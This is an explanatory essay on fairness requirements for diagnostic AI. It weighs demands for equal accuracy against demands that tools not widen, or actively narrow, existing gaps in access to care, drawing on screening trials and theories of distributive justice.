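# Fairness requirements for diagnostic AI and existing inequalities in access to healthcare

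## Diagnostic tools, access to care and three different demands

Diagnostic AI is software that uses machine learning to detect, rule out or suggest a disease. Machine learning programs pick up patterns from examples instead of following rules written by a person. Hospitals and clinics use diagnostic AI on X-rays and photographs of the eye, and the public use it by typing symptoms into chatbots. Governments, health bodies and researchers increasingly want these tools to narrow, or at least not widen, the differences in care between rich and poor, town and country, or ethnic groups.

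People who call for fairness in diagnostic AI often mean different things. Some want a tool that works equally well for everyone who takes the test. Others would accept any tool that doesn't widen the existing gap in care, while a more ambitious group wants the gap to shrink. A tool can meet one of these demands and fail another, so each needs to be defined before anyone can argue about which should be a requirement.

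### What counts as diagnostic AI

The best-tested tools examine medical images alongside a doctor. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports on the MASAI trial, in which researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either this routine or screening with AI. The software marked suspicious spots on each mammogram and gave it a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of the cancers, against 73.8% without it, and false alarms were equally rare in both groups. The radiologists' reading work fell by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. The accuracy figures are for radiologists working with the software, which might do better or worse alone.

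Other tools give a result with no specialist present. Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina, at the back of the eye, which can go unnoticed until it threatens a person's sight. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the IDx-DR system to detect it. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, describe this as the first autonomous diagnostic AI the agency had authorised in any field of medicine. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* explains that "autonomous" here means no physician reviews the image on the spot, but the output is a decision about referral to a specialist, not a final diagnosis. Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, tested a later system, AEYE-DS. An operator with no experience of eye photography takes one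 picture of each eye, and within a minute or two the software reports whether it has detected more-than-mild retinopathy.

Google's AMIE is a chatbot that asks patients about their symptoms by text and then offers possible diagnoses. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), researchers tested it on people with urgent complaints at a primary care practice and rated its lists of possible diagnoses about as good overall as those of the practice's doctors. This evidence is early, and Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) notes that the study ran at a single hospital without a comparison group, that Google's parent company paid for it, and that physicians watched every chat. The physicians never had to stop a chat on the preset safety grounds, but they corrected or added to as many as six.

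General chatbots are a borderline case. Hundreds of millions of people ask ChatGPT for health advice each week, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?* Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils ChatGPT Health to Review Test Results, Diets* (2026) reported that OpenAI does not intend its health feature to provide formal diagnoses. But a chatbot that suggests diseases that might explain reported symptoms counts as a diagnostic tool, whatever its maker calls it.

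### Access to care and the care pathway

Access to care is the ability of people who need care to reach it, have an examination, get a result and receive treatment. Levesque, Harris and Russell (2013), in *Patient-centred access to health care*, describe it as a sequence in which a person perceives a need for care, seeks care, reaches it, obtains it and has the need met. At each step, a feature of the service has to fit an ability of the person. For example, a clinic must make itself known to patients who can recognise that something is wrong, and its patients must be able to pay what it charges. The authors also describe casual workers who cannot leave work to see a doctor, and societies that forbid casual physical contact between unmarried men and women, where a mostly male staff makes care less acceptable to women.

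Researchers disagree about whether access to healthcare includes the quality of care. On the narrow view, it covers only whether people can get care, so a village with a bad diagnostic test has the same access as a city with a good one. Levesque and colleagues take the broader view that people who can use only poor services have restricted access, which makes a test's accuracy one part of access among others.

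In diagnosis, the sequence is a care pathway in which the service reaches the person, the person takes the test, the result is correct, someone follows it up, and treatment begins. People drop out at every step. With retinopathy, many drop out before the test. Dvey-Aharon and colleagues report that even in developed countries, more than half of people with diabetes miss the recommended yearly eye examination. Even a perfectly accurate tool cannot help a patient whose eyes nobody photographs. A patient whom the tool does flag still needs an appointment with an eye specialist, transport to it and, if the specialist confirms the disease, treatment.

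Software directly affects the middle step, the correct diagnosis. It can also affect the step before, by moving the test from the eye hospital to a family doctor's office or a van, and much of the hope for better access depends on this. But putting a tool into clinics does not guarantee that many patients will use it. The manufacturer of IDx-DR reports that more than 1,000 clinics have the system, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*. Dvey-Aharon and colleagues, several of whom work for a competitor, estimate that the first two autonomous systems together accounted for less than 0.1% of US retinopathy screenings several years after their approval.

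### The inverse care law

New tools arrive in health systems that already serve some people much better than others. The classic account is *The Inverse Care Law* by Julian Tudor Hart (1971), a general practitioner (GP) in a Welsh mining village. He wrote that the availability of good care "tends to vary inversely with the need" for it, and that this pattern is stronger where market forces govern medical care.

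Tudor Hart conceded that most of his evidence was not statistical, but he did report that 80% of doctors' surgeries in predominantly working-class areas dated from before 1900, compared with less than half in middle-class areas. Doctors in middle-class areas had smaller patient lists and were more likely to have access to certain X-ray examinations, so the gap already extended to diagnosis. Between 1961 and 1967, the share of people in England and Wales who lived in areas short of doctors doubled from 17% to 34%. He proposed that doctors who can choose where to work tend to choose comfortable areas, and that well-equipped hospitals attract still more staff and equipment.

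Recent evidence supports the first clause. The Health Foundation's *Tackling the inverse care law* (2022) describes practices in deprived parts of England as relatively underfunded and short of doctors. Blane, Lunan and Mercer (2025), in *Can we tackle the inverse care law in general practice?*, report the same pattern in Scotland, where the most deprived areas have fewer GPs, nurses and office staff. The second clause is more controversial, and Blane and colleagues do not rely on it in their argument. However, *Addressing the inverse care law in Scottish general practice*, a 2025 review, describes the law as operating in most countries, and more strongly where patients pay or insure themselves than where taxes fund the service. The British figures also show that the law persists under tax funding.

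Tudor Hart was writing about doctors and buildings. *Technology-driven diabetes care* extends his idea to inventions such as insulin pumps and continuous glucose monitors, which wealthier patients adopt quickly while patients with low incomes face barriers of money, education and internet access. If diagnostic AI spreads in the same way, it will go first to the people who need it least, even without any defect in the software.

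### Inequality and inequity

A health inequality is a measurable difference in health or care between social groups, and the term does not imply blame. Margaret Whitehead, a British public health researcher, defined a health inequity as an inequality that is both avoidable and unfair. The European office of the World Health Organization (WHO) published her paper on this distinction in 1990, according to WHO's *Concepts and principles for tackling social inequities in health*. A journal version, *The concepts and principles of equity and health*, followed in 1992.

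An inequity in health is an inequality that is both avoidable and unfair. Women live longer than men in most countries, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice, Inequality, and Health* argues that any part of this gap that biology makes inevitable is not unjust. Skiers break more legs than people who stay at home, and they could avoid it, but few would call the difference unfair. The shortage of GPs in the poorest parts of England is a good candidate for an inequity, because a government could pay for more doctors there and the patients who go without did nothing to deserve it.

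"Avoidable" is the harder half of the definition to pin down, because what people can avoid depends on what they know how to do and who is willing to pay for it. Tudor Hart gives the example of diphtheria, which became preventable in the early 1930s. England and Wales still had 50,000 cases in 1941, 2,400 of them fatal, because nobody had begun a systematic national immunisation campaign before the war. A new diagnostic tool can also change what is avoidable. When only an eye specialist could detect retinopathy, late diagnosis in a remote district was hard to prevent. Once a novice with a camera can do the test in two minutes, much of that late diagnosis becomes avoidable, and an old inequality starts to look like an inequity even though nothing in the district has changed.

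### Three measures of accuracy

The demands also depend on what it means for a test to be accurate. The percentages that Dvey-Aharon and colleagues report for the first AEYE-DS trial correspond to these counts of participants:

| | Retinopathy | No retinopathy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool flags the person | 53 | 35 | 88 |
| Tool clears the person | 4 | 370 | 374 |
| Total | 57 | 405 | 462 |

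Sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom the test flags, was 93% (53 of 57). Specificity, the share of people without the disease whom the test clears, was 91% (370 of 405). Positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who have the disease, was 60% (53 of 88). So four in ten of the people this quite accurate tool flagged did not have the disease. A false alarm means an afternoon of worry for someone who lives near an eye clinic, and may also mean a day's lost wages and a long bus ride for someone who lives far from one.

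Positive predictive value depends on how common the disease is, as well as on the tool. In the older IDx-DR trial, the system flagged 173 of 198 people with the disease and cleared 556 of 621 without it. Its sensitivity (87%) and specificity (90%) were both lower than those in the table, but about 73% of the people it flagged had the disease, against 60% for AEYE-DS. This is because Abràmoff and colleagues deliberately enriched their sample with likely cases, so about 24% of participants had the disease, against 12% in the AEYE-DS trial. Similarly, a tool with the same sensitivity and specificity for two social groups will have different positive predictive values if the disease is more common in one group. This is one way measures of accuracy can conflict.

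### The three demands

**Equal accuracy** requires the tool to work as well for each group as for the others. Someone has to choose the groups, the measure and the allowed difference. For example, a rule might let sensitivity differ by at most three percentage points between women and men. The comparison covers only people who take the test, so it leaves out how many in each group never take it and what happens after the test to those who do. Checking for equal accuracy means breaking down a tool's results by subgroup (patients who share a trait such as sex, age, skin tone or income), which *From bedside to bench* calls an important step for predictive tools in medicine.

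The other two demands concern the gap in care. Let A be the group that the health system served better before the tool arrived, and B the group that it served worse. Count everyone in each group who has the disease, including those whom no test has ever reached, and call them the people in need. Someone benefits if they get through the whole care pathway, from needing care to receiving treatment that helps. Then write:

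- a₀ and b₀ for the shares of people in need who benefit in groups A and B before the tool;
- a₁ and b₁ for the same shares after it.

The gap before is a₀ − b₀, and the gap after is a₁ − b₁, both in percentage points.

**No worsening.** Using the tool must not widen the gap: a₁ − b₁ ≤ a₀ − b₀.

**Reduction.** Using the tool must narrow the gap: a₁ − b₁ < a₀ − b₀.

The no-worsening demand can be rearranged as a₁ − a₀ ≤ b₁ − b₀, so group B must gain at least as many percentage points as group A. The reduction demand requires group B to gain more than group A. Any tool that meets the reduction demand therefore also meets the no-worsening demand, but the reverse does not hold. If group B overtakes group A, the gap becomes negative, and the demands then apply to its absolute value.

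These formulas have no separate term for accuracy. Accuracy still affects the result, since a person whose case is missed does not benefit, but it is only one step among several. The formulas also leave out harm from false alarms, which has to be counted separately.

### Three test cases

The figures below are invented, and serve only to show how the definitions work.

| Case | Group A benefits | Group B benefits | Gap | Equal accuracy | No worsening | Reduction |
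|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally accurate tool, sold only to wealthy hospitals | 60% → 70% | 40% → 40% | 20 → 30 | Met | Failed | Failed |
| Less accurate tool, placed where there was no test | 60% → 60% | 0% → 30% | 60 → 30 | Failed | Met | Met |
| Same gain everywhere | 60% → 70% | 40% → 50% | 20 → 20 | Either | Met | Failed |

In the first case, the maker tests its tool on patients from both groups and finds that it flags 90% of the disease in each. It then sells the tool at a price that only wealthy hospitals can pay, and those hospitals mostly treat group A. The accuracy figures stay equal, but the gap grows by half. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* warns of this kind of two-tiered care, with sophisticated tools concentrated in rich institutions. *Artificial Intelligence for Neonatal and Perinatal Mortality Prevention* describes a more severe version,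 in which the countries with the most newborn deaths are the least able to buy or run the tools.

The no-worsening demand is stronger than a similar principle about who is left worse off. *Medical artificial intelligence and the right to health* argues that better results overall are not enough if the people left worse off come disproportionately from groups that already carry the heaviest burden. A tool that leaves group B no better or worse off than before satisfies that principle but fails the no-worsening demand, which concerns the gap between the groups.

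In the second case, by contrast, the tool is less accurate for group B but halves the gap. Suppose a maker offers its software with a good desktop camera in the cities and a cheap handheld camera in a district that has never had an eye test. City hospitals replace their old test with the new one, with no change in results. In the district, the handheld camera's poorer images lower sensitivity from 90% to 80%. Of every 100 people there with the disease, the new service reaches 50, flags 40 and gets 30 into treatment. If the maker had sold only the handheld version, and it had worked equally badly for everyone, it would have fully met the equal-accuracy demand, but people in the district would still have had a worse test than the one city hospitals already used.

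A similar trade-off has come up in practice. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a version of the IDx-DR technology for a cheaper, more compact handheld camera, which takes one image of each eye and covers less of the retina. Dvey-Aharon and colleagues cite a sensitivity of 81% for it, against roughly 87% for the desktop original. Their own system reached 92% and 93% in two trials with a handheld camera, so a portable test need not be less accurate. A buyer who is told that poorer districts must accept lower accuracy should ask whether that is still true.

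The case also depends on what happens after the test. *Artificial intelligence, autism care, and health equity* accepts that a tool of modest accuracy may have substantial value where no specialist pathway exists, but only if it sorts patients safely, shortens waiting and widens access. If the 40 flagged people in the district had no eye specialist to go to, group B's share would stay at zero. Gavi's *Smarter healthcare, unequal outcomes?* reports that a South African programme with 33 mobile clinics, which uses AI to examine chest X-rays for tuberculosis, had screened more than 450,000 people by December 2024. That total does not measure b₁, the share of people with tuberculosis who are successfully treated.

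The third tool meets the no-worsening demand exactly but fails the reduction demand, although it looks the fairest because both groups gain ten percentage points. It may or may not be equally accurate for both groups, since a tool that is less sensitive for group B but reaches more of its members could produce the same equal gains. Whether the tool narrows the gap also depends on how the gap is measured. In percentage points, the gap is unchanged. But group A goes from 1.5 to 1.4 times as likely as group B to benefit, which suggests a narrower gap, while group B goes from 1.5 to almost 1.7 times as likely as group A to miss out, which suggests a wider one.

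Tudor Hart had this kind of case in mind when he looked back at Britain before its National Health Service (NHS). He wrote that because care had been so unequal, it was "not enough simply to improve care for everyone", and some redistribution towards the worse-served areas was necessary. Blane and colleagues favour a compromise known as proportionate universalism, in which everyone gets the service but its scale and intensity rise with disadvantage. Giving every clinic a diagnostic tool, with extra staff and outreach in the poorest areas, would follow that model. It could make the third case meet the reduction demand without taking anything from group A.

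The first case shows that equal accuracy does not guarantee that a tool meets either of the other two demands. The second shows that a tool can narrow the gap without equal accuracy, and the third shows that a tool can avoid widening the gap without narrowing it.

### Who has to meet a demand

None of the definitions specifies who is responsible for meeting it. Each demand can fall on the maker of a tool, on the purchaser (a hospital group, an insurer or a national health service), on the clinic that uses it, or on the state. All four can help achieve equal accuracy. The maker seems the natural one to hold responsible because it chooses the training data and runs the trials, but a purchaser can refuse any tool that comes without results by subgroup, a regulator can make such results a condition of sale, and a clinic can check the tool on its own patients. Gavi suggests a version of this last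 option, testing a screening tool with data from the rural and urban clinics that will use it, and adjusting the tool if it misses more cases in one population than in another.

Responsibility for the gap is harder to assign, because no single party controls the whole care pathway. The maker sets the price and decides whether the software will run on an old computer with a weak internet connection. The purchaser decides which sites get it. The clinic decides whom to invite and how persistently to follow up with people who do not return, and the state decides how many specialists are available to treat patients. *Hype vs Reality in the Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Workflows* recommends that developers build affordable models for basic hardware, and that governments and nonprofit organisations pay for infrastructure and training in places that lack them. *Medical artificial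 intelligence and the right to health* starts from human rights law and places the duty to weigh equity on states.

The same demand can be reasonable for one of these parties and impossible for another. A health ministry introducing a national screening programme can plan for group B to gain more than group A, and can pay for the vans, staff and follow-up appointments this requires. A small company selling eye-screening software can promise equal sensitivity within a stated margin, and perhaps a lower price for poor districts, but it cannot promise that patients will get an appointment with an eye specialist.

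## Should a tool have to reduce inequalities it did not cause?

A company that sells eye-screening software did not create the shortage of eye specialists in poor districts, and neither did the clinic that buys the software. People who make the reduction demand still want someone in this chain to narrow a gap that existed before the tool arrived. The no-worsening demand is easier to defend, since most people accept that nobody should add to an injustice. The stronger demand needs an argument, and the most natural one has four premises:

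1. Existing differences in access to care are unjust.
2. Those who shape a health system have a duty to reduce unjust differences, as well as a duty not to add to them.
3. Diagnostic tools can reduce these differences at an acceptable cost.
4. A requirement on the tool is the right way to carry out the duty.

If all four premises are true, regulators or purchasers should require diagnostic tools to narrow the gap. Each premise faces a serious objection, and the replies change what the requirement should be.

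### Are the existing differences unjust?

The philosopher Norman Daniels gave the best-known argument that access to care is a matter of justice. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, people have a claim to health care because good health helps to preserve their fair share of opportunity. Illness limits the jobs and plans open to a person. A lorry driver who goes blind from retinopathy, for example, loses their livelihood. If a yearly photograph of the eye would have saved their sight, and drivers in the next city got one, unequal access to screening deprived them of opportunities that the other drivers kept.

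The public health researchers Margaret Whitehead and Göran Dahlgren argue in a paper for WHO that essentially all systematic differences in health between socioeconomic groups in a European country are unfair, because social conditions produce them and policy can change those conditions. The American researcher Paula Braveman offers a way to tell which differences are avoidable. In *A Health Disparities Perspective on Obesity Research*, she treats the health of the most privileged groups as a sign of what should be possible for everyone. If city patients with diabetes rarely go blind, blindness from diabetes in the countryside is probably avoidable too.

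The main objection is that medical care may do less for health than Daniels's argument assumes. Wester (2023), in *Health, Health Care, and Equality of Opportunity*, cites research suggesting that income, education, housing and working conditions largely shape people's health. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, American men in the top 1% of incomes live 14.6 years longer than those in the bottom 1%. In a survey it cites, 38% of people in the poorest third reported fair or poor health, compared with 12% in the richest third. Adjusting for health insurance reduced this difference but did not remove it. If the aim is to protect opportunity, a government might do more by building houses than by buying scanners. The philosopher Gopal Sreenivasan has raised this kind of objection against Daniels.

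This is a good reason to doubt that equal care would produce equal health, but the premise doesn't require that it would. The premise concerns people who already have a treatable disease, and a diagnosis often matters a great deal to them, whatever made them ill. Whitehead and Dahlgren concede that poor access to care may not be the major cause of unequal health, but they still want the health sector to improve access, "to put its own house in order".

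The objection does limit where the premise applies. Daniels, in *Equity of Access to Health Care*, notes that there is no consensus on what equitable access involves, partly because some health services are far more urgent than others. The case for requiring a tool to reduce inequalities is stronger if it detects cancer than if it grades acne. Differences in use are also not always unjust. Whitehead and Dahlgren think it would be inequitable to press screening on people who don't want it, and object only when distance, cost or some other barrier stops people who do. A gap in screening rates is therefore a reason to find out why people stay away before calling it an injustice.

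### Who has to repair an injustice they did not cause?

Even if the gap is unjust, a software company doesn't necessarily have to help close it. In *Equality or Priority?*, Parfit (1995) distinguishes two kinds of egalitarian. Telic egalitarians think inequality is bad in itself, so they always see some reason to reduce it, whatever its cause. Deontic egalitarians think only that we have certain duties about inequality, such as a duty to share things fairly. Some of them may think we are responsible only for the inequalities we produce ourselves, which would excuse a company that didn't cause the gap.

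Parfit imagines that we are about to hand out resources in equal shares when a gust of wind scatters them unequally. Someone whose only concern is to avoid favouritism can say that we need not gather them up and start again, since nobody chose who got more. A software maker might likewise say that it did not decide where the clinics are, and promises only to treat every patient's scan alike.

But where clinics open depends on how governments pay doctors and which services insurers cover. Tudor Hart's doctors chose comfortable areas because the system let them. So even if people are responsible only for inequalities they cause, governments and insurers can still be held to account for this one, because their decisions create and maintain it. Governments have also openly accepted a duty to reduce health inequalities. *The concepts and principles of equity and health* recounts that in 1984 the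 32 member states of WHO's European region unanimously agreed on 38 health targets, the first of which was about equity. According to *Health and legal literacy for migrants*, governments that have signed the main human rights agreements have moral and legal obligations to reduce barriers to medical care, particularly for the most vulnerable. *Health promotion, the social determinants of health, and urban health* quotes WHO's Commission on Social Determinants of Health, which called the reduction of health inequities "an ethical imperative".

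This leaves open what a private company owes. The most useful account comes from the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, who wrote about injustices that arise when many people follow accepted rules and no one in particular is to blame. In her main example, the clothing industry, a shopper who buys a cheap shirt has not mistreated the worker who sewed it, but takes part in the process that keeps the worker's conditions bad. Young held that everyone who takes part shares a responsibility to help change the process, and that the share is larger for those who have more power over it, gain more from it, or are better placed to act together.

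A company takes part in this sense when it trains its software on records from well-equipped hospitals, designs it for their cameras and sets its price by their budgets. It has some power over the outcome, and it profits. But Young distinguished this shared responsibility from liability, the kind of fault for which a court can order someone to pay. Her account gives the company a reason to join an effort to serve poor districts, though it gives much weaker support to a rule that punishes the company if the gap stays open.

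Some people would rather base the company's duty on what it takes from patients. *Building a Healthier Future*, a white paper from the NAACP, a US civil rights organisation, describes data as the main currency of the AI economy and proposes agreements that give patients more power over theirs. If patients supply the data, they seem to have a claim on the product. Parfit finds that theories of fair exchange generally give no claim to people with nothing to contribute, and this argument has the same weakness. Someone whom no clinic has ever examined has no records to supply, so the argument does least for the people with the worst access to care.

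### Costs and delay

The third premise is partly a question of fact, and evidence from deployments shows that some tools can narrow gaps in testing. The NAACP white paper reports a University of Texas at Austin survey of 230 providers who mainly treat uninsured patients. The providers thought AI could help patients who live far from specialist care by collecting and analysing their medical measurements outside the clinic. But when asked for the top benefit, 39% named lighter administrative work and only 23% named more accurate diagnosis. The leading barriers were worries about data privacy (32%), too little staff training (20%) and lack of money (17%). These are opinions about what might happen, but they suggest that software is only part of the cost for the poorest clinics.

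A tool can also free up resources that nobody then moves to where they would help most. In the Swedish mammography trial, AI reduced the amount of reading radiologists had to do. When a tool does this, a health service could use some of the time saved to help regions short of radiologists, or the same hospitals could use it to shorten their own waiting lists.

The objection is that extra requirements cause delay. To show that its tool narrows a gap, a maker needs trials in rural clinics, agreements with local health services and enough follow-up to see who received treatment. A large company can afford this, but a small one may give up. In the meantime, patients who could have had a test go without, and those who have no other way to get one lose the most.

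The harm from delaying a tool depends on where it would have been used. If an expensive system would spend its first five years in private hospitals, an extra year of trials does very little harm to patients in poor districts, though it also harms the private hospitals' patients. If a cheap phone-based test would have reached villages within months, delay hurts the people the rule is meant to help. The harm also depends on when the evidence is due. Requiring proof before sale can delay a tool for years, but there need not be any delay if the tool can go into use first and the purchaser must then report whom it reached.

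Whitehead and Dahlgren deny that health services must choose between better health overall and smaller gaps. They call this "a false trade-off", since no country gives up on one aim to pursue the other. This is a fair description of national strategies, which contain hundreds of programmes. It is less convincing for a single tool with a fixed budget, because money spent on a van in one district can't go to a clinic elsewhere. The premise is plausible for many tools, but "acceptable cost" has to be argued case by case.

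### A duty on the tool or on its purchaser

Requiring a diagnostic tool to reduce inequalities it did not cause is hardest to justify when it is a condition of selling the tool. No manufacturer controls the whole care pathway, so a manufacturer could do everything in its power and still fail to meet the requirement because, for example, a regional government closed a hospital.

Requiring each new tool to reduce inequality would also block improvements in areas of medicine where care is already fair. If two groups have equal access to care for a disease, there is no gap to narrow, so no new tool for that disease could meet the requirement, however many lives it saved.

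Both problems ease if the duty falls on whoever buys or pays for the tool. A national health service can apply the requirement to its whole eye-care programme, use one tool in city hospitals and another in vans, and judge their combined effect. An insurer can pay more for a test in a district with few clinics, or pay the full fee only when a flagged patient has seen a specialist. The NAACP's policy paper *Building a Healthier Future* (2026) makes most of its proposals at this level. It recommends regular audits of AI tools that support diagnosis in Medicare and Medicaid, the US public insurance programmes for older people and people on low incomes, with results that patients and clinicians can see. It also recommends federal investment in broadband, training and staff for clinics that serve poorer patients. The audits would mostly test equal accuracy, so it is the investment that could narrow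 a gap in access.

Payers cannot reduce these inequalities in every case. A private insurer whose customers all belong to the well-served group cannot narrow the gap by changing how it pays for their care. A general chatbot that suggests diagnoses may have no medical purchaser, since people use it on their own phones. If anyone is responsible for how such tools affect inequality, it has to be the maker or the state.

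The fourth premise therefore holds only in a revised form. The requirement makes more sense for a programme that uses diagnostic tools than for each tool, and it should fall mainly on the people who decide where the programme is offered.

### A tool that helps everyone and widens the gap

The argument so far rests on the assumption that a narrower gap is better. That assumption is hardest to defend when a tool helps both groups but helps the well-served one more. Suppose a service now finds a disease in 60% of the people who have it in a well-served group, and 30% in a badly served group. A new tool would raise these figures to 80% and 40%. Both groups would benefit, but the gap would grow from 30 to 40 percentage points.

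To compare this with the alternatives, suppose also that 1,000 people develop the disease each year, 800 of them in the well-served group, and that everyone whose disease the service finds gets treatment. The health service has four options:

| Option | Well-served group | Badly served group | Gap in points | Cases found per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 60% | 30% | 30 | 540 |
| Tool as offered | 80% | 40% | 40 | 720 |
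| Weakened tool | 65% | 40% | 25 | 600 |
| Tool with outreach | 75% | 50% | 25 | 700 |

The weakened tool is the same software with some of its alerts switched off for the well-served group. In the outreach option, the service moves some money from city clinics to mobile testing. The figures are invented, but they show where theories of fair distribution disagree.

A strict egalitarian cares only about the gap, and so prefers no tool to the tool as offered, even though the tool would find 180 more cases a year, 20 of them in the badly served group. The strict egalitarian is also indifferent between the weakened tool and the tool with outreach, because both have the same gap. Hardly anyone holds this view. Parfit describes a more common position, pluralist egalitarianism, in which equality and people's well-being both matter. Pluralists have no formula for weighing the two. Here they would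 weigh 180 extra cases found each year against a gap ten points wider, and most would probably release the tool.

Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more the worse off the person who receives it. They do not care about the gap between people as such. Parfit compares this to people at high altitude, who find it harder to breathe but would find it just as hard if nobody were lower down. The tool as offered helps people in both groups and harms no one, so a prioritarian should prefer it to no tool, however much extra weight the worse off receive. Compared with the tool as offered, outreach finds 20 more cases in the badly served group and 40 fewer in the well-served one, so a prioritarian should choose outreach only if a case found in the badly served group counts more than twice as much as one found in the well-served group.

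It is not obvious that helping a patient should count for more because they belong to a badly served group. Two people with the same undetected cancer are in much the same danger, whichever group they belong to. The patient in the badly served group has a stronger claim only if we compare their whole lives, including income and earlier illness. Parfit treats whether to compare whole lives or present needs as a real choice, because the person with the more urgent need today may have had the better life.

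Sufficientarianism holds that everyone should have enough, and that inequalities above that level are tolerable. Whether the tool is acceptable therefore depends on where that level is set. If a decent service must find at least 40% of cases in every group, the tool is good enough as offered. If it must find at least 50%, the tool is good enough only with outreach. Falling short of the 50% threshold is a reason to do more for the badly served group, but not a reason to prefer having no tool, because the tool as offered still brings that group closer to the threshold.

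**Maximin**, a rule associated with John Rawls, ranks options by how well the worst-off group does. Outreach comes first, with 50%, and having no tool comes last, with 30%. The tool as offered and the weakened tool tie at 40%, because only the worst-off group's result counts. A common refinement breaks such ties by comparing results for the next-worst-off group, which would favour the tool as offered.

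The tool as offered fails both the no-worsening demand and the reduction demand, but of these positions only strict egalitarianism supports doing without it. Using either demand to decide whether patients may have the tool therefore relies on a view that almost nobody accepts. The demands are more useful as a guide to how a service should use the tool. A defender of maximin would favour outreach, as would a sufficientarian with a threshold of 50% or a prioritarian who gives enough weight to the worse off.

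A growing gap in detection can also be an early warning that the badly served group is about to lose treatment, which matters whether or not one values equality. The tool as offered finds 160 more cases in the well-served group and 20 more in the badly served one. If both groups rely on the same surgeons, 160 of the 180 new patients in the queue come from the group that already finds it easier to get an appointment. Waits lengthen, and patients from the badly served group may end up with less treatment than before. The example excluded this possibility by assuming that everyone gets treatment, but it can happen in a real service.

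### The levelling-down objection

Levelling down makes groups more equal by making the better-off group worse off and no one better off. Parfit uses it to challenge telic egalitarians, who think inequality is bad in itself. Their view implies that removing an inequality is always in one way an improvement. It would then be in one way better if a disaster blinded everyone who can see, even though no blind person would benefit, and many people find that impossible to believe.

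Egalitarians can agree that levelling down, such as blinding the sighted to make everyone equal, is wrong all things considered, because they also care about how well off people are. Parfit (2012) thinks the levelling down objection still counts against them, because a theory can give the right verdict overall and still be implausible about what counts in favour of an outcome. The philosopher Larry Temkin accepts that a world where only some are blind is in some respect worse than one where all are, though he would still not blind anybody. In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, he argues that the objection can be resisted. Much of its force comes from the assumption that an outcome can be better or worse only if it is better or worse for someone, which Temkin doubts. Many people think it bad if the wicked flourish while the good suffer, even where changing it would help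 nobody.

Supporters of fairer healthcare do not have to settle this dispute. A deontic egalitarian can say that we have reason to remove an inequality only when doing so helps people who are worse off, and so never has to welcome levelling down. Whitehead and Dahlgren take the same position in practice, writing that "levelling-down is not an option." They say that if more babies of rich parents died while the death rate of poor babies stayed the same, the gap would narrow, but everyone would rightly see a tragedy.

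The reduction demand does not rule out the weakened tool, however. Compared with having no tool, it raises detection from 60% to 65% in the well-served group and from 30% to 40% in the badly served one. The gap narrows because the badly served group improves faster, which is the sign of success that Whitehead and Dahlgren look for. The problem appears only in a comparison with the tool as offered. The weakened version misses 120 more cases a year, all in the well-served group, and helps no one. A sound version of the demand therefore needs a second test of whether the service could do better for one group without doing worse for the other.

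Developers can unintentionally weaken a tool while trying to make it fairer. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) describes an imaginary system that predicts lung cancer and misses more cases in Black patients than in white ones. The developers first relabel as high risk some of the Black patients whom the software was least confident in labelling low risk. This catches more cancers but causes more false alarms. Eventually there are too many false alarms to continue, and a gap remains. The developers can still close it by relabelling some white patients from high risk to low risk. The system then misses cancers at the same rate in both groups, but this last step leaves more white patients with cancers that nobody follows up and helps no Black patients.

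Standard methods push developers towards lowering the better-off group's figures because they select the most accurate model that treats the groups equally. Changing the labels of doubtful cases reduces accuracy only slightly, and both groups have such cases. The most accurate way to make the figures meet is therefore to raise one group's and lower the other's. Raising only the worse-off group's figures means changing labels that the software is more confident about, which produces more errors. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran two popular fairness toolkits on standard non-medical datasets, and both lowered the figures of the group that had been doing better. They also cite work by Zietlow and colleagues, who found that most fairness methods for image recognition made the software miss more cases on average in every group. A developer who reports only the difference between groups would not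 notice, because the difference shrinks whether the worse-off group improves or the better-off group declines.

As a remedy, Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum rate constraints. The developer sets a floor that each group must reach, such as a sensitivity of 85%, instead of requiring equal figures for both groups. Lowering the better-off group's figure then does nothing to meet the requirement. In a demonstration on census data about adults' incomes, they raised the rate of favourable decisions for women to match the rate for men without reducing the men's. Accuracy was lower than an ordinary fairness method would have achieved for the same degree of equality. They have not shown how this trade-off would work in a clinic, where lower accuracy could mean biopsies for healthy people. The approach resembles sufficientarianism, and someone still has to decide how high the floor should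 be.

The criticism does not apply when the better-off group's loss helps another group. Making the software worse for white patients frees no resources for Black patients, because one patient's correct diagnosis does not use up another's. Appointments, vans and surgeons are limited, so giving more to one group can leave less for another. In the outreach option, detection in the well-served group is five points lower than it could be because the money went to the worse-served group. That redistribution may or may not be worth it. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept a loss to one group when it is necessary to improve the situation of another.

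### Withholding a tool and attaching conditions

Much of the opposition to requiring diagnostic tools to reduce existing inequalities is opposition to withholding useful tools. A regulator withholds a tool if it refuses to authorise it until the tool would reduce those inequalities. It could instead authorise the tool and set conditions for those who sell or buy it, such as a lower price for poor districts, a set share of the machines for clinics that have none, or public figures on who received a test.

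Suppose, in the example, that a regulator holds the tool back for a year, and this pressure leads the health service to pay for outreach from the second year on. Compared with immediate release of the tool as offered, the badly served group has 20 fewer cases detected in the first year and 20 more in every later year. It breaks even at the end of the second year, so the delay is not against its long-run interests, contrary to what critics say about the people who need tools most. But the well-served group has 160 fewer cases detected in the first year and 40 fewer in each later year.

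Now suppose the regulator releases the tool at once, on condition that outreach begins within a year. The badly served group loses nothing in the first year and gains the same 20 cases a year afterwards. The well-served group avoids the first year's 160 missed cases. The condition is better for both groups if the health service starts the outreach on time, as promised.

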